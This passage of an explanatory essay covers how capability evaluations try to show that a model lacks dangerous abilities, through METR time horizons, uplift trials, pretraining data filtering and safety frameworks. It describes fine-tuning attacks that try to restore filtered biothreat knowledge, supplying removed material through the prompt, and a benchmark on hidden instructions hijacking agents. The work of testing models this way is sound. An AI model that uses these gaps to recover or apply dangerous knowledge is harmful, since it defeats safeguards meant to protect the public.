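A developer could also argue that a model is too weak in general to do anything as difficult as a serious attack. One measure of general ability is METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. METR estimates it mainly from software tasks, so it doesn't require a catalogue of attacks.

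A model with a two-minute horizon will almost certainly fail at an operation that takes an expert several weeks, whatever technique it tries. General evidence of this kind has helped in practice, as when METR's estimates for Opus 4.6 and other Claude models informed its agreement with Anthropic's finding.

A model can sometimes complete tasks longer than its time horizon. Suppose the chance of success at a task that takes a person t hours is 1 ÷ (1 + t/h), where h is the horizon. This gives 50% when t equals h, which matches the definition of the horizon. A model with a one-hour horizon would complete a 20-hour task about 5% of the time. In 50 independent attempts, it would have about a 91% chance of at least one success. Real curves may fall faster or more slowly than this invented one, and small differences in the curve matter a great deal for long tasks.

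The horizon also depends on the tasks. A model may be much better at finding flaws in code than its average on software tasks suggests, or much worse at avoiding detection. Evaluators also run out of tasks that are long enough. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure. Evaluators can therefore use a general measure to clear a weak model with little effort, but the measure becomes less informative for more capable models, for which developers most need an answer.

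### Controlled trials

In an uplift trial, evaluators randomly assign people to work with or without a model, then compare how many in each group succeed. Evaluators don't need to predict how the model will help, because participants can use it however they like. When a threshold concerns how much a model helps novices, a trial measures that help directly, so it requires fewer assumptions than a multiple-choice test.

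The comparison group is essential. In the Mythos 5.2 exercise, the figures for what people could have done without the model came from graders' estimates and participants' opinions. METR, which has run randomised trials of AI's effect on programmers, doubts that people can judge this accurately.

Small trials often cannot exclude a large effect. Suppose 150 novices attempt a laboratory procedure, 75 with a model and 75 without. Seven (9.3%) succeed with the model and four (5.3%) without it. The difference is 4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −4 to +12. The evaluators would report no significant effect, but the results are also compatible with the model more than tripling the success rate, from about 5% to about 17%.

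The same caution applies to the real laboratory trial with 153 participants, which found "no significant effect", because an effect can exist without reaching statistical significance. Evaluators can make such a result more useful by stating beforehand how large an effect would be dangerous and recruiting enough people to detect it.

Trials also take a long time. Stronger models were available by the time that trial's results came out in February 2026. Its participants were novices, so it could not show how much a model would help an expert.

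### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

A developer can try to keep a model from learning dangerous knowledge. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after filtering out text related to biological threats. The filtered models did much worse than unfiltered ones on questions about such threats, but about as well on unrelated subjects.

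The researchers then attacked the models by training them on the missing material. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training, on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. That was more than ten times as much as models withstood when researchers had tried to suppress the knowledge after the original training. This is unusually good evidence that the filtered models lack the capability, because it comes from how the developers made them and from a determined attempt to undo the filtering, as well as from questions the models failed to answer.

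However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt. An attacker with the right documents, or an agent that can search for them, could therefore supply what the filter removed. The models were also far smaller than today's leading ones, which may be better at working out missing facts from related science.

Filtering also needs a list, though of dangerous subjects rather than attacks. Someone has to decide which subjects belong on it, and a novel weapon might depend on research that looked harmless. Filters also miss some of the documents they are meant to remove. If a training set contains a million dangerous documents and the filter catches 99% of them, 10,000 remain.

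The AI Security Institute's later work on protein models was less encouraging about whether the effects of filtering last through further training. Filtering suits narrow knowledge that few legitimate users need, so it is much less promising for limiting hacking capabilities.

### What officials ask for

Regulators have mostly asked developers to set their own thresholds and explain how they test for them. The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of the most powerful general-purpose models, who can show that they comply by signing a Code of Practice. METR quotes the code's Measure 4.1, which requires signatories to define measurable tiers for each risk they identify, including at least one tier that the model has not reached.

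Every signatory's framework includes a negative finding, because for each risk the company has to name some level of danger that its model does not reach. But a company can meet this requirement by setting the top tier very high, so having such a tier shows little about how safe the model is.

California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that includes how they define thresholds and assess whether a model has capabilities that could cause a catastrophe. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports that developers can be fined up to $1 million for breaking their own framework, although it is legally unclear what counts as breaking it.

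Stelling and colleagues scored the safety frameworks of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria taken largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Most companies scored close to zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks, because their frameworks focus on categories chosen in advance. Thresholds often depended on undefined words such as "severe". The scores reflect what companies had written by 2025, which may differ from what they do, and several have since revised their frameworks. But a law that holds companies to their own frameworks can't make them search for novel attacks unless the frameworks include that commitment.

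The main federal testing body in the US is CAISSI, formerly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It tests models and helps build benchmarks. Anthropic notes that one of these, built with the UK's AI Security Institute and the company Gray Swan, measures how easily hidden instructions can hijack an agent. This work measures particular models under particular conditions. A developer can cite the results in a negative finding, but they are not official clearance.

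No official body appears to certify that a model lacks a dangerous capability. The closest thing is an outside review, such as the one of Opus 4.6 in which METR agreed with the company's conclusion about a particular risk and explained what its agreement depended on.

Most specialists would probably think it is too early to certify that a model lacks a dangerous capability. More than 100 contributors from 13 countries updated the Singapore Consensus after meeting in May 2026. They kept its judgement that current tests are generally not enough to rule out a given harmful capability. They added that the worst behaviour testers find is normally only a lower limit on the worst a model could do, and that established methods cannot give high confidence about worst cases. They want evaluators to report the version of the system, its tools and environment, how they tried to bring out its abilities,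 what counted as success, and the assumptions that connect the results to real risk.
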